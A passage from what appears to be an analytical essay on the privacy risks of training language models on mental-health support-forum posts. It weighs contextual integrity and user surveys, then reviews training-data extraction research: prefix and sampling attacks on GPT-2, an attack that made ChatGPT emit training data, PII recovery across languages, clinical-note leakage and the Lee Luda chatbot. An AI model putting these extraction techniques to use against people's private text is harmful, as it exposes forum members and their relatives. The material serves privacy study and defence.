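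On average, participants rated the scenarios' appropriateness at 37.6 out of 100. Ratings were about 4 points lower when nobody told them about the collection than when someone asked for their consent. Ratings fell by 2 points if personal identifiers stayed in, and by 1.4 if the conversations weren't anonymised. Participants rated training future AI models about as appropriate as improving the user's experience with AI, and gave similar ratings to scenarios involving a technology company and a hospital. They rated scenarios involving health conversations no lower than those involving conversations in general.

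The low scores suggest that people disliked nearly every option, not that they accept AI training. Tran and colleagues' model of the ratings predicts a score of only about 41 for a hospital that asked first, anonymised the conversations and removed identifiers. They emphasise informed consent, but telling people about the collection scored within half a point of asking them, so the result is better evidence that people want to know than that they want the power to refuse.

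The finding applies only partly to Ruth. She might object less than a ChatGPT user because she wrote for anyone who opened the page, while the user writes to a company in what feels like private. But she might object more because she never chose to deal with an AI company. The participants also judged only uses of their own conversations, so their answers don't show whether Ruth's sister would object.

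A survey of Meta users is more directly relevant to AI training on posts. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, in which 7% wanted the company to use their personal data for AI training and 27% had never heard of the plan. noyb, a privacy campaign group, commissioned the survey while it was considering a class action against Meta. The 7% figure may also understate acceptance, since many people tolerate things they wouldn't say they want. The respondents were thinking of ordinary Facebook and Instagram posts.

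Naveen Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Discourse and Emotional Dynamics in Mental Health Information Interaction on Reddit*, studied what people say about privacy unprompted. They collected 10,119 posts and 65,385 comments from 14 subreddits, four of which are about data law and security rather than mental health. They report that talk of privacy rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, but that figure is doubtful because they also say they collected posts from 2022 onwards. In the mental health subreddits, such talk was sporadic and mostly followed well-known incidents. The search terms covered health privacy law, data breaches and cyberattacks, so the study can't show what members think of AI training. Members of these subreddits did, however, often mention HIPAA to express a general worry about confidentiality and trust. HIPAA wouldn't normally bind a subreddit, but people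 who invoke it evidently think some duty of confidence ought to exist.

None of these researchers asked members of a support community about AI training. Their findings still make it unlikely that members shared their troubles on the understanding that companies would train models on their posts. It is much less clear how many would object. In *The 7th PrivaCI report*, Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider (2025) summarise a talk by Bilgesu Sumer of KU Leuven, who argued that people who post publicly don't expect AI training, but also that large technology companies get them used to losing their privacy. If expectations were all that mattered, a company could make scraping acceptable by doing it for long enough, which is a good reason for Nissenbaum's second step.

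### Whether the new flow is justified

In the second step, the analyst compares the new information flow with the old one, first by who gains and who loses, then by wider values such as fairness, and finally by the purposes of the setting.

The developer gains a better product, and people who bring their distress to a chatbot may get better answers, though Kim and colleagues' experiment did not settle whether they do. The losses fall into four kinds.

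Training on a support post could expose the person who wrote it. Someone who knows Ruth might recognise her in a model's answer and learn that she once feared she would harm her baby. For this to happen, the model must reveal something from her post and the reader must connect it with her.

**Exposure of relatives.** Her sister runs a similar risk without having had any sympathy or advice in return.

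**Loss of the power to delete.** People who post about sensitive matters often delete their posts. Reagle checked posts several months after they went up and found that users had deleted 48% on three popular advice subreddits and 32.4% on a group of subreddits mostly about mental health and addiction, compared with about 20% on technology subreddits. Most deletions on the advice subreddits came within the first day or week, so a crawler that arrives the same evening will collect many posts that would be gone a month later.

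Once a developer has trained on a post, deletion comes too late, as the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warns. Reddit requires its licensees to respect deletions, but Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* asks how a company would do that with a model it has already trained. Not every community treats deletion as a right, however. On r/AmItheAsshole, a bot copies each post into a comment, without the username, so that the discussion still makes sense if the author deletes the post.

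Lobban and colleagues consider a feeling of safety fundamental to a forum's survival, and warn that users may leave if they disagree with what others do with their data. A related study, which Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider summarise, found something similar in queer communities on Reddit. Some members turned other people's posts against them, and users took down posts about their identity in response to hate speech. The study shows that members withdraw after an attack, but a web crawl is far less hostile, so it is unclear whether they would withdraw over AI. If they did, people who only read the forum would lose out too, and Lobban and colleagues say these readers are the vast majority of forum users.

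Members can only censor themselves over training they have heard about, so a developer could avoid this last harm by not disclosing the training. But Tran and colleagues' participants objected most to not being told.

The second level, fairness, mostly counts against the developer. Members write without pay, often at the worst time of their lives, while platforms license the results and AI companies sell access to the models. The best reply is that many people in distress can't get a therapist, and that it would also be unfair to deny them a better chatbot. Nissenbaum's method gives no way to weigh these claims against each other. Three researchers at the symposium, Roemmich, Schaub and Martin, proposed a minimum standard to settle such conflicts. They borrow from the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which lists what a person needs for a dignified life, such as bodily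 health and ties with other people. Under their proposal, a flow is unjust if it pushes someone below the minimum for any of these needs, however much it benefits others. If colleagues learned of the sister's diagnosis and shut her out, the flow would be unjust even if it also led to better advice for a thousand new mothers.

At the third level, the purpose of Ruth's forum is to let people with postnatal depression help each other. A chatbot that answers a frightened mother well serves part of that purpose, but it could also draw her away from the forum, so she wouldn't be there to answer the next person. The rule that doctors report certain diseases also overrides what patients might prefer, but the doctor reports a specific fact to an authority that needs it for public health. The developer of a general-purpose model takes everything, and uses it to train a model that will also write advertisements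 and debug code.

By this test, training a general-purpose model on the posts is hard to justify when nobody has told the members. A model that only helps volunteers write replies, like Kim and colleagues', is easier to justify because it stays close to what the posts were for, and a community could decide for itself whether to use it.

### Collection without output

Stout considers only what a model discloses, but contextual integrity covers two flows of information. The first is from the forum to the developer, and the second, if it happens, is from the developer to a stranger. Brown and colleagues judge the first flow on its own, which is possible because it already has a sender, a recipient, subjects, a type of information and a condition of transfer.

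Search engines copy a page to send people to it, while a model developer copies it to make something that works without it. So although forums have rarely complained about search engines processing their posts in bulk for decades, that doesn't show that training on the posts is acceptable, even if nobody at the company reads them. Lobban and colleagues also warn against "function creep", in which researchers reuse data for purposes that nobody approved. They argue that someone who lets researchers use her posts to improve a forum's design has not agreed to let them predict her behaviour. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the purposes in advance.

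So collection can break the terms by itself, but it causes only some of the harm. Ruth loses the power to delete her posts as soon as the developer trains on them, and she may write less freely once she finds out. Her sister never posted, so neither harm applies to her. She was included without agreeing to it, but whether that ever affects her life depends almost entirely on what the model can reveal.

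## How much text can be extracted from models trained on the web

Researchers use two kinds of attack to find out what training text a model can reproduce. They can generate a large amount of text and look for passages copied from the training data, or they can enter the opening of a training passage and check whether the model continues it word for word. The first method shows what a stranger might find by chance, but it misses much of what the model has memorized because nobody knows which prompts would produce it. The second finds far more, but it only works for someone who already has part of the post.

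### How the attacks work

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, define extractability precisely for tests that prompt a model with the true opening of a passage. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token opening *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p*, choosing its most probable token at each step. They counted a success only if the last 50 tokens of a passage, about 25 words, all matched. To test a 300-token post of Ruth's, a researcher would enter the first 250 tokens and compare the model's output with the last 50. One wrong word would count as a failure, even if the output gave her sister's diagnosis correctly.

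An attacker who has no opening to start from must sort copied passages from invented ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, began with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. Memorized text tends to have low perplexity, but so do the numbers from 1 to 100, "I love you" repeated many times, and software licences that appear on thousands of sites. So the team also measured how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink each text. Repetitive text compresses well, so a passage that the model predicts easily but zlib can barely compress is more likely to be memorized. Comparing the model with a smaller version of itself works in a similar way, because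 a smaller model has less capacity to memorize rare text.

### What came out of GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They generated 600,000 samples, ranked them in several ways, and picked 1,800 from near the top of the rankings. They searched the web for matching text, and OpenAI confirmed their findings by checking the samples against the training data. Memorized text appeared in 604 of the 1,800 samples. The most successful method started from a few words of ordinary web text and ranked the results with zlib, and 67 of its 100 candidates were memorized.

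Most of the 604 memorized samples were fairly impersonal, such as news headlines, error logs and licences. Forum posts and wiki entries, which the team counted together, accounted for 53. Another 46 samples named individuals outside the news, and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private individuals. The 604 samples are about 0.1% of everything GPT-2 generated, but this is a minimum because the team checked only 1,800 samples. The percentage describes GPT-2's output, so it doesn't show how much of the training data the model had memorized. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) answer the title question of *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* with "Most likely not".

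One GPT-2 sample was a chat about transgender rights between two usernames. Wallace and colleagues explain that GPT-2 made up the conversation, but that the usernames were real and appeared online only in leaked logs of private chats. GPT-2 therefore exposed two people's usernames and attributed invented opinions on a sensitive subject to them. Another sample described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named someone who died in a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. A model trained on a support community could similarly attach an invented confession to a real member's username, and a researcher who counted only exact copies of training text would miss it.

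Carlini and colleagues also recovered text that had since disappeared from its original web page, such as old error logs, so deleting text from a page can come too late to keep it out of a model.

GPT-2 reproduced some passages that came from a single web page, including part of a chat with six participants' usernames. This doesn't show that a model can reproduce text posted only once, because a single page can contain the same text many times. One page in the training data listed links to Reddit threads, some of them hundreds of times. GPT-2 reproduced every link researchers tested that appeared at least 33 times, and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the whole dataset about 12 times, so a link that appeared 33 times was used in training roughly 400 times. Developers now typically train on most of their web text only once, although the Olmo 3 team repeated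 its highest-rated pages up to seven times.

The wording of a prompt also greatly affected how much memorized text GPT-2 produced. Given only "3.14159", it produced the first 25 digits of π, but with "pi is" in front, it produced 799. The team found some memorized passages by prompting the model with a few words of web text. None of these passages came back reliably when the team entered the same words again, but nearly all did when it entered everything that came before the memorized part.

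### Size, repetition and context

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured these effects systematically, mainly in open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. These models were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of web pages, books, code and other text.

Each tenfold increase in a model's size raised the share of test passages it reproduced by 19 percentage points. To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the team also tried the passages on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a similarly sized model trained on the Pile completed 40%. This is a less demanding version of the two-model comparison that Hartmann and colleagues describe.

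Extraction also rose steeply with repetition. Models rarely reproduced a passage that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but a 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of passages that occurred about 100 times. Longer prompts also increased extraction, with the largest model completing 33% of passages when given the first 50 tokens and 65% when given the first 450.

Those percentages are high because the team chose many repeated passages. When they drew passages from the Pile at random, the largest model completed about 7% even when given a very long opening, and GPT-2 completed 2%. They concluded that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

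The share of training text that can be extracted from one family of models doesn't reliably predict the share for another. Meta trained its OPT models on data that overlapped with the Pile, after removing repeated text. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest model in Carlini and colleagues' main experiment, which was over 500 times smaller. The researchers could not tell whether Meta's careful data preparation had prevented memorization or whether the two datasets differed too much to compare.

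The test also undercounts because it accepts only the true continuation of each passage. When the team looked for the output anywhere in the Pile, the success rate for passages that occurred about 100 times rose from 15.8% to 32.6%. Even that search misses altered copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) warns that a model can change memorized text just enough to make it look new. If a model returned Ruth's paragraph with "my sister" changed to "my sibling", the search would miss it, but any relative who read it would recognise the story.

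Ruth wrote each of her posts once, so results for unrepeated text matter most to her. Carlini and colleagues found that their models rarely memorized such text. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) report a seemingly opposite result in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They took 1,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occur only once in the Pile, and gave the first half of each to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model generated 20 possible endings for each passage, and they chose the one it assigned the highest probability. With the best settings, the chosen ending matched the original exactly for 50.7% of the passages.

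This doesn't mean a model would return half of Ruth's posts, because the passages came from a benchmark built for extraction research and are not a random sample of the web. "Once" also refers to the exact sequence of 100 tokens, so a legal notice with a new date counts as a new passage even if the model has learned from a thousand almost identical notices. Ruth's account of her worst week has no such near-duplicates unless other people copied it. The experiment does show that an unrepeated sequence can be recoverable, so a developer can't declare a post safe just because it appears once.

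### Chatbots and repeated attempts

A chatbot is harder to attack than the models in these experiments because its developer has trained it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that this extra training hides memorized text without removing it. They used existing methods to extract gigabytes of training data from open models. Those methods were not enough for ChatGPT, so they devised an attack that made it abandon its conversational style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate.

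The figure compares the attack with ordinary use, so it doesn't measure what share of ChatGPT's answers contained copied text. OpenAI has since replaced that version of ChatGPT. The result is still a good reason to distrust a developer's report that a chatbot rarely repeats training data in normal conversations. Brown and colleagues accept that a model poses a low risk if current attacks extract little from it, but not that it fully preserves privacy, because attacks improve.

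Leaks can also happen without an attacker. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes Lee Luda, a ScatterLab chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The authorities fined the company for collecting users' data without consent. This one badly run product doesn't show how often language models leak personal data in general.

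Most chatbots choose each token at random, favouring probable ones, so the same question can get different answers. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes recent research that accounts for this by measuring the probability that a model will return a passage. Older tests recorded only whether it did. Researchers have used this approach to recover excerpts of copyrighted books from open models.

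Suppose a certain question makes a model return a passage from Ruth's post with probability 0.001. Someone who asks once will almost certainly not see it. The probability that it is missing from all of 1,000 independent answers is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 3,000 answers, it rises to 95%.

The older test, which always takes the most probable token, can miss text that random sampling would extract. Suppose a model predicts 49 tokens of a 50-token passage with near certainty but gives the remaining correct token a probability of only 0.001. The older test would fail every time because another token would be more probable at that point, while random sampling would return the passage about once in 1,000 attempts. Conversely, if every correct token has a probability of 0.87, the older test succeeds every time,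 but sampling again returns the whole passage only about once in 1,000 attempts, since 0.87⁵⁰ is roughly 0.001.

An attacker who samples 1,000 answers also has to pick out the right one. Al Sahili and colleagues could check their choices against the original text, but a stranger asking about Ruth's sister could not. If 300 answers mentioned bipolar disorder, 400 depression and the rest something else, the stranger would learn very little. A long, unusually specific passage that appeared several times in identical wording would be much more convincing.

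Repeated sampling also happens by accident when many people use the same chatbot. If a million people asked that question, about 1,000 of them would receive the passage. Hardly any would realise that a real woman had written it, though someone who knew her might recognise it.

### Real personal data and convincing inventions

Models readily produce email addresses that don't exist, so counting everything that looks like personal data overstates how much has been extracted. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured this overstatement in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. They tested seven open models, all trained on the Pile, which includes emails from Enron, and checked the output against a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers compiled from those emails.

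Given 5,000 prompts, one model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which only 27 were on the list. For phone numbers, the figure was 15 out of 939. Some of the other email addresses may have been real ones from elsewhere in the Pile, so 27 is a minimum, but most were probably made up.

Larger models produced more real email addresses. In four models that differed only in size, the average number of verified addresses rose from 1 to 6, 88 and 263 as the models grew from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Under the same conditions, 0.3% of the smallest model's apparent addresses were real, compared with 7.5% for a 6-billion-parameter model outside that group. That larger model produced 413 real addresses when prompted with the opening words of real training emails, and almost as many, 374, when prompted with blank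 email templates, which an attacker could write knowing only the format of the text.

Makhlouf and colleagues then combined the results from all seven models and checked how often each recovered item had occurred in the Pile.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
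| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The risk of extraction barely changes over a detail's first dozen or so occurrences in the training data, then climbs quickly. Some details extracted after only a few occurrences may be lucky guesses. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a model could produce a real email address by following the pattern of first name, surname and company. Phone numbers in one office often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities, so a model that generates enough numbers will produce some real ones. Makhlouf and colleagues count these guesses as leaks because they still reveal a real person's details.

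Many addresses recur because they are in email signatures, which people copy into every reply. Some forums also print a signature under each of a member's posts, and people in support communities may use it to list their diagnosis, medication and children's birthdays. If Ruth had one, her 40 posts would contain 40 copies of it, and replies quoting her could add more. The signature would be much easier to extract than any single post, unless the developer removed the repeats. The percentages in the table are for email addresses and would not apply exactly to a line of medical history, but Carlini and colleagues found the same steep rise for ordinary text.

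The test closest to forum text is in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* by Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026). They used the Common Crawl part of the Pile, which includes blogs, forums and news pages, and collected passages leading up to 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave the model 200 tokens from each passage and checked whether it produced the correct detail next. A 6-billion-parameter model known to have been trained on these pages reproduced 726 of the email addresses (15%), 1,020 of the handles (11%) and 495 of the phone numbers (17%).

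Nazare and colleagues also tested newer models from Meta and Alibaba. The 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 produced 329 email addresses (7%) and 388 phone numbers (13%). Neither company has confirmed training on these passages, but Nazare and colleagues infer that the companies probably used at least some of them. That inference is reasonable for phone numbers, because nobody could work out a full number from the surrounding text. Email addresses are weaker evidence, because it may be possible to guess an address from a passage that names a person and an employer.

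The team then translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no exact copies, so the models had almost certainly never seen that wording. Even so, the Llama model gave 91% as many correct handles when prompted in Italian as in English. The best results were lower for email addresses (69%) and phone numbers (29%). Models trained mainly on English did much worse. A developer who checks for leaks only in English could therefore miss prompts in other languages that extract the same information.

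Rewording the passages reduced the number of correct handles and email addresses more than translating them did. Paraphrasing the English text cut the number to between a quarter and a third of the original, and paraphrasing it in another language cut it to about a tenth. This suggests that much of the original result came from memorization, because rewording should have had less effect on guesses based on names and employers. Ruth also has some protection, because her sister's colleague has never read the post and would ask about it in his own words. These experiments suggest that he would get much less out of a model than someone who pasted in half the thread.

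### Posts from support communities

None of these experiments measured how many support community posts a deployed chatbot will reproduce. The 53 forum and wiki entries extracted from GPT-2 may not have included any. Nazare and colleagues did not report forums separately, and they looked for contact details, which members of support communities mostly avoid posting. A post about an overdose may contain no name, address or phone number, so such a test would miss it.

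The existing results allow only a rough judgement. A long personal post that appears once is probably hard to extract word for word, especially for someone who has never seen it. Repeated text is at higher risk, such as a signature, a widely quoted plea for help, or a post that other websites copied. Stout's figure of 1–4% for leading models is more recent than most of these experiments, but it could be far too high for Ruth's posts, which are neither repeated nor predictable. It could be too low for the posts that spread furthest, which in a support community are often the most distressing.

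The older results are harder to apply to current chatbots because the models tested were smaller. The largest model in most of these tests has 6 billion parameters, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2022 that leading models were already more than 200 times larger. Current models would memorize much more if only size had changed, but developers have also changed how they select and clean their data and how often they reuse it. The OPT result illustrates the effect of such changes. Overall, a support post could be more or less likely to be memorized now than in the older tests.

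Ruth can't easily find out whether a developer used her posts. Du and colleagues report that, in careful tests, membership inference on the web text in a model's main training does no better than guessing, largely because developers typically train on each text only once. Combining weak signals from many passages works better, so testing all 40 of her posts together would have a better chance than testing one. But a negative result would not show that her posts were safe from extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues cite research in which the texts most vulnerable to membership inference were not reliably the ones an attacker could extract.

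Researchers could measure the risk directly with Dolma, a training dataset whose Reddit posts are public. They could take long first-person posts from its support subreddits, enter the opening of each into a model trained on Dolma, and sample many continuations. Repeating the test with posts written after March 2023, when the Reddit collection ended, would show how much the model could guess about posts it wasn't trained on. The researchers would need to count correct facts as well as exact copies. They could run the tests on their own computers, without sending anyone's post to an AI company. Only the developer of a commercial chatbot knows which posts the chatbot was trained on, so only the developer could run the same test on it with confidence.

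## What leaks when a model is trained on intimate text

Medical records are the closest tested substitute for support posts. Both follow someone's illness over months or years and mention relatives, work, drinking and fear. Clinics also hold the full text, so researchers who train a model on these records can check its output against the originals.

### What an attacker needs to know

In an early test, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III collection. The notes came without patients' names, so the researchers added invented ones and tried to make the model connect a name with a condition. Their fairly simple methods recovered no meaningful amount of sensitive information, but they warned that larger models, and models that write whole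 passages, might leak more.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested a model of that kind. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, for three passes over 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes included patients' real names, and Stanford University's ethics board waived the consent requirement. Patients had 14 notes on average, and half had records spanning 3.8 years or more. Every patient's history included at least one of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion, any of which could seriously harm them if it came out.

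The team then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a patient. The least informed knew only age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. Others also had the patient's name, or the name and a partial list of medicines. A better informed attacker had the name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor's name and location of the practice, most of which would appear on an appointment reminder. The best informed also had the beginning of the latest note. For each attacker, the model wrote a note about the patient, and GPT-5 judged whether the note revealed the diagnosis in any wording. The team removed medicines that would reveal the diagnosis and excluded patients whose diagnosis appeared in the part of the note the attacker already had.

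They scored the results with AUROC, the probability that the attack rates a random patient who has a diagnosis as more likely to have it than a random patient who doesn't. Ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

| What the attacker knows | Average of six | Depression | Bipolar disorder | HIV | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, children | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
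| The same, with name | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| The same, with name and medicines | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Name, date of birth and appointment details | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| The same, with the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the doctor's account of the problem | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

An attacker who knew only the basic facts about someone's life did little better than chance (0.528 on average), and adding the name barely helped. Appointment details raised the average to 0.739. Even then, guesses about depression stayed close to chance. Nearly half the patients in the training data had depression, and the model mentioned it in about three quarters of its notes, so a mention was weak evidence that a particular patient had it. Bipolar disorder, which affected only 4.3% of the patients, leaked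 much more. Similarly, a reader of a postnatal depression forum would learn nothing new from Ruth's own diagnosis but would notice her sister's.

An AUROC doesn't show how many people the model exposed, partly because Ronaghi and colleagues counted only outputs that clearly stated or denied the diagnosis. For HIV, given appointment details, that left 62 of the 200 patients they tested from the training data. About 49 of the 62 had HIV, and the model never attributed it to any of the 13 who didn't. When the answers are simply yes or no, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the people with the diagnosis whom the model identified, and the people without it whom the model cleared. To reach the published score of 0.816, the model must have identified about 31 of the 49:

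(31/49 + 13/13) / 2 ≈ 0.816

Roughly 90 of the 200 patients had HIV, so the model exposed about a third of them. By the same calculation, it exposed about a third of the patients with bipolar disorder and more than half of those who had had an abortion. It made no false accusations for HIV or bipolar disorder, and about one for abortion. Most patients with HIV were therefore not exposed, but an employer or a violent partner could have relied on the model whenever it named someone.

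### Memorization or a good guess

A model might guess a diagnosis correctly just from the patient's age or the location of the practice. To rule this out, Ronaghi and colleagues assembled a set of 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half had notes in the training data and half did not, and half of each group had the diagnosis. The team matched the groups for age, sex and number of notes, then ran the same attacks on all of them.

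When the attacker knew appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.223 higher for patients in the training data. Patients outside it therefore scored about 0.516, which is close to chance, so nearly all the attack's success came from the model's training on the patient's own notes. For attackers who knew less, the difference was never more than 0.024. This comparison takes far less computation than training a second model without one person's record, which Hartmann and colleagues suggest, but it can only show an average effect. It is also weaker for HIV, where the difference was largest (0.32), because the proportions of men and women among patients with HIV differed noticeably inside and outside the training data.

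Extra knowledge may not fully explain why appointment details helped so much. For the less informed attackers, Ronaghi and colleagues wrote a short description of the patient and added the words "patient note:". They formatted the appointment details exactly like the top of a real note, so the model was continuing the true opening of a text it had trained on. Carlini and colleagues' tests show how effective that is. A clerk who handles the notes every day would know this layout, but a husband who finds an appointment reminder would probably know only the facts. He might get much less out of the model than the table suggests, though Ronaghi and colleagues don't report what happens when someone puts the same facts in an ordinary question.

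### Copied text and revealed facts

Ronaghi and colleagues also measured copying by finding runs of at least 30 tokens that matched the patient's own notes. These runs made up 4.8% of the output for the least informed attacker and 85.6% for the best informed. When the attacker had appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one such run, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes. In more than a quarter of the copied runs, the model had joined text from separate notes. Someone who knew about one appointment could therefore recover material from other appointments.

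Much of this text was harmless. With appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", which clinics' software or staff insert into many notes. In the section that lists symptoms for each part of the body, the share was about 87.5%. Of the copied stretches, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of over 8,000 patients, so a model can memorize and reproduce text like that without revealing anything about anyone.

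Other stretches were both revealing and unique to one patient. Of these, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes, because doctors often paste text from the last visit into the next. The other 62.5% occurred word for word in only one note. This suggests that a model could memorize Ruth's posts even though she wrote each one only once. However, the model in this study was trained on each note three times, and the same facts may have appeared elsewhere in different words.

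The attacker who had the doctor's account of the problem extracted the most copied text, but was slightly worse at recovering diagnoses than the one who had only appointment details. The two attacks covered slightly different patients, so this small difference may mean little. Still, a developer who measured only copied text would think the attack using the doctor's account was much more dangerous.

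Revealed facts are harder to count than copied words. A person checked 300 of GPT-5's judgements and found that 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because GPT-5 had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 symptom-only verdicts on the model's outputs and reversed 890. A test on forum posts would produce many more such cases, since members often describe how they feel without naming a condition.

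The scores also leave out relatives. If an output mentioned bipolar disorder only as family history, the team classed it as ambiguous and didn't count it. But family history was one of the ten sections that supplied about 80% of the copied text, so the model did reproduce what patients had told their doctors about parents and sisters. The study doesn't report how often this exposed a relative, which is the risk that Ruth's sister faces.

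### How much training it takes

Three passes through the notes may have been more than the model needed. Its error on notes from patients it had not trained on was lowest after the first pass and then rose, while its error on the training notes kept falling. This usually means a model has begun to memorize details at the expense of general patterns. Developers who wanted the best medical model would probably have stopped after one pass, but Ronaghi and colleagues report leakage only for the model trained for three.

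Stopping training when a model performs best doesn't prevent leakage. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using the records of 10,000 patients admitted to hospital through a Yale emergency department. They kept each model as it was when it made the smallest error on new patients. One model reached that point after seven passes through the records, when its diagnoses were also most accurate. But its copying from the records had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass. Three more passes after the seventh made the diagnoses worse and increased copying by about half.

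Given the first 50 tokens of a training record, the two models reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the rest of it in 2.3% and 4.6% of cases, up from zero before they were trained on the records. Given the first 500 tokens, they did so in 28.2% and 30.5% of cases, up from 7.2% and 8.8%. The rates before training show that some passages in hospital records can be predicted from the preceding text alone.

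Li and colleagues then ran software to find identifying details in 10,000 outputs from one of the models, and checked each result against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 details, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The names may include doctors as well as patients. Li and colleagues give no comparable count for the untrained model, so some of the ages could be correct by chance.

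They also read 200 outputs, picked at random from those that overlapped noticeably with the original records, and found 30 identifying details that the software had missed, mostly the patient's sex. Another 98 items were sensitive without being identifiers in the usual sense, including 19 mentions of alcohol, drug or tobacco use and similar histories, 36 laboratory findings or medicines, and 34 references to family members. Most of the family references only recorded that a relative, such as a daughter, had supplied the medical history, but two concerned a family trauma, such as a father's death. Support posts are full of this sort of detail. Because the sample included only overlapping outputs, the counts show what a model can repeat but not how often it does.

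### The chatbot that forwarded private messages

ScatterLab's Korean chatbot Lee Luda was trained on messages between friends and couples, which resemble support posts more than a doctor's notes do. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* presents the chatbot's leaks as an example of memorization, but the Korean regulator's findings suggest a simpler cause, which is that Luda chose its replies from a database of real messages.

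According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, ScatterLab trained the algorithms of its chatbot, Lee Luda, on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of two of its other apps, without trying to remove names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database and programmed Lee Luda to answer by choosing one of them. If the chatbot gave a stranger someone's address, it was probably repeating a message that a real woman had sent to somebody else, which it could have done even if the model had memorized nothing.

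In April 2021 the regulator fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. The terms of the two apps mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator decided that users could not have known from this that their messages would go into a chatbot. ScatterLab had also put its models on GitHub together with 1,431 messages, which could be read without attacking a model. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations and showed which people were friends or partners.

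In June 2025, a Seoul court rejected ScatterLab's arguments that it had disguised the data well enough and that the training counted as scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won ($73) and 400,000 won. ScatterLab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

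Lee Luda is therefore poor evidence about what models retain, but it is a good warning about chatbots that look things up. A chatbot that searches Ruth's forum while answering a question can quote her exactly, however little the underlying model learned from her. This kind of leak is easier to stop than one from a model trained on her message, because the operator can delete the message from the database. ScatterLab announced that it would discard both the database and the model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

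### Models trained on mental health subreddits

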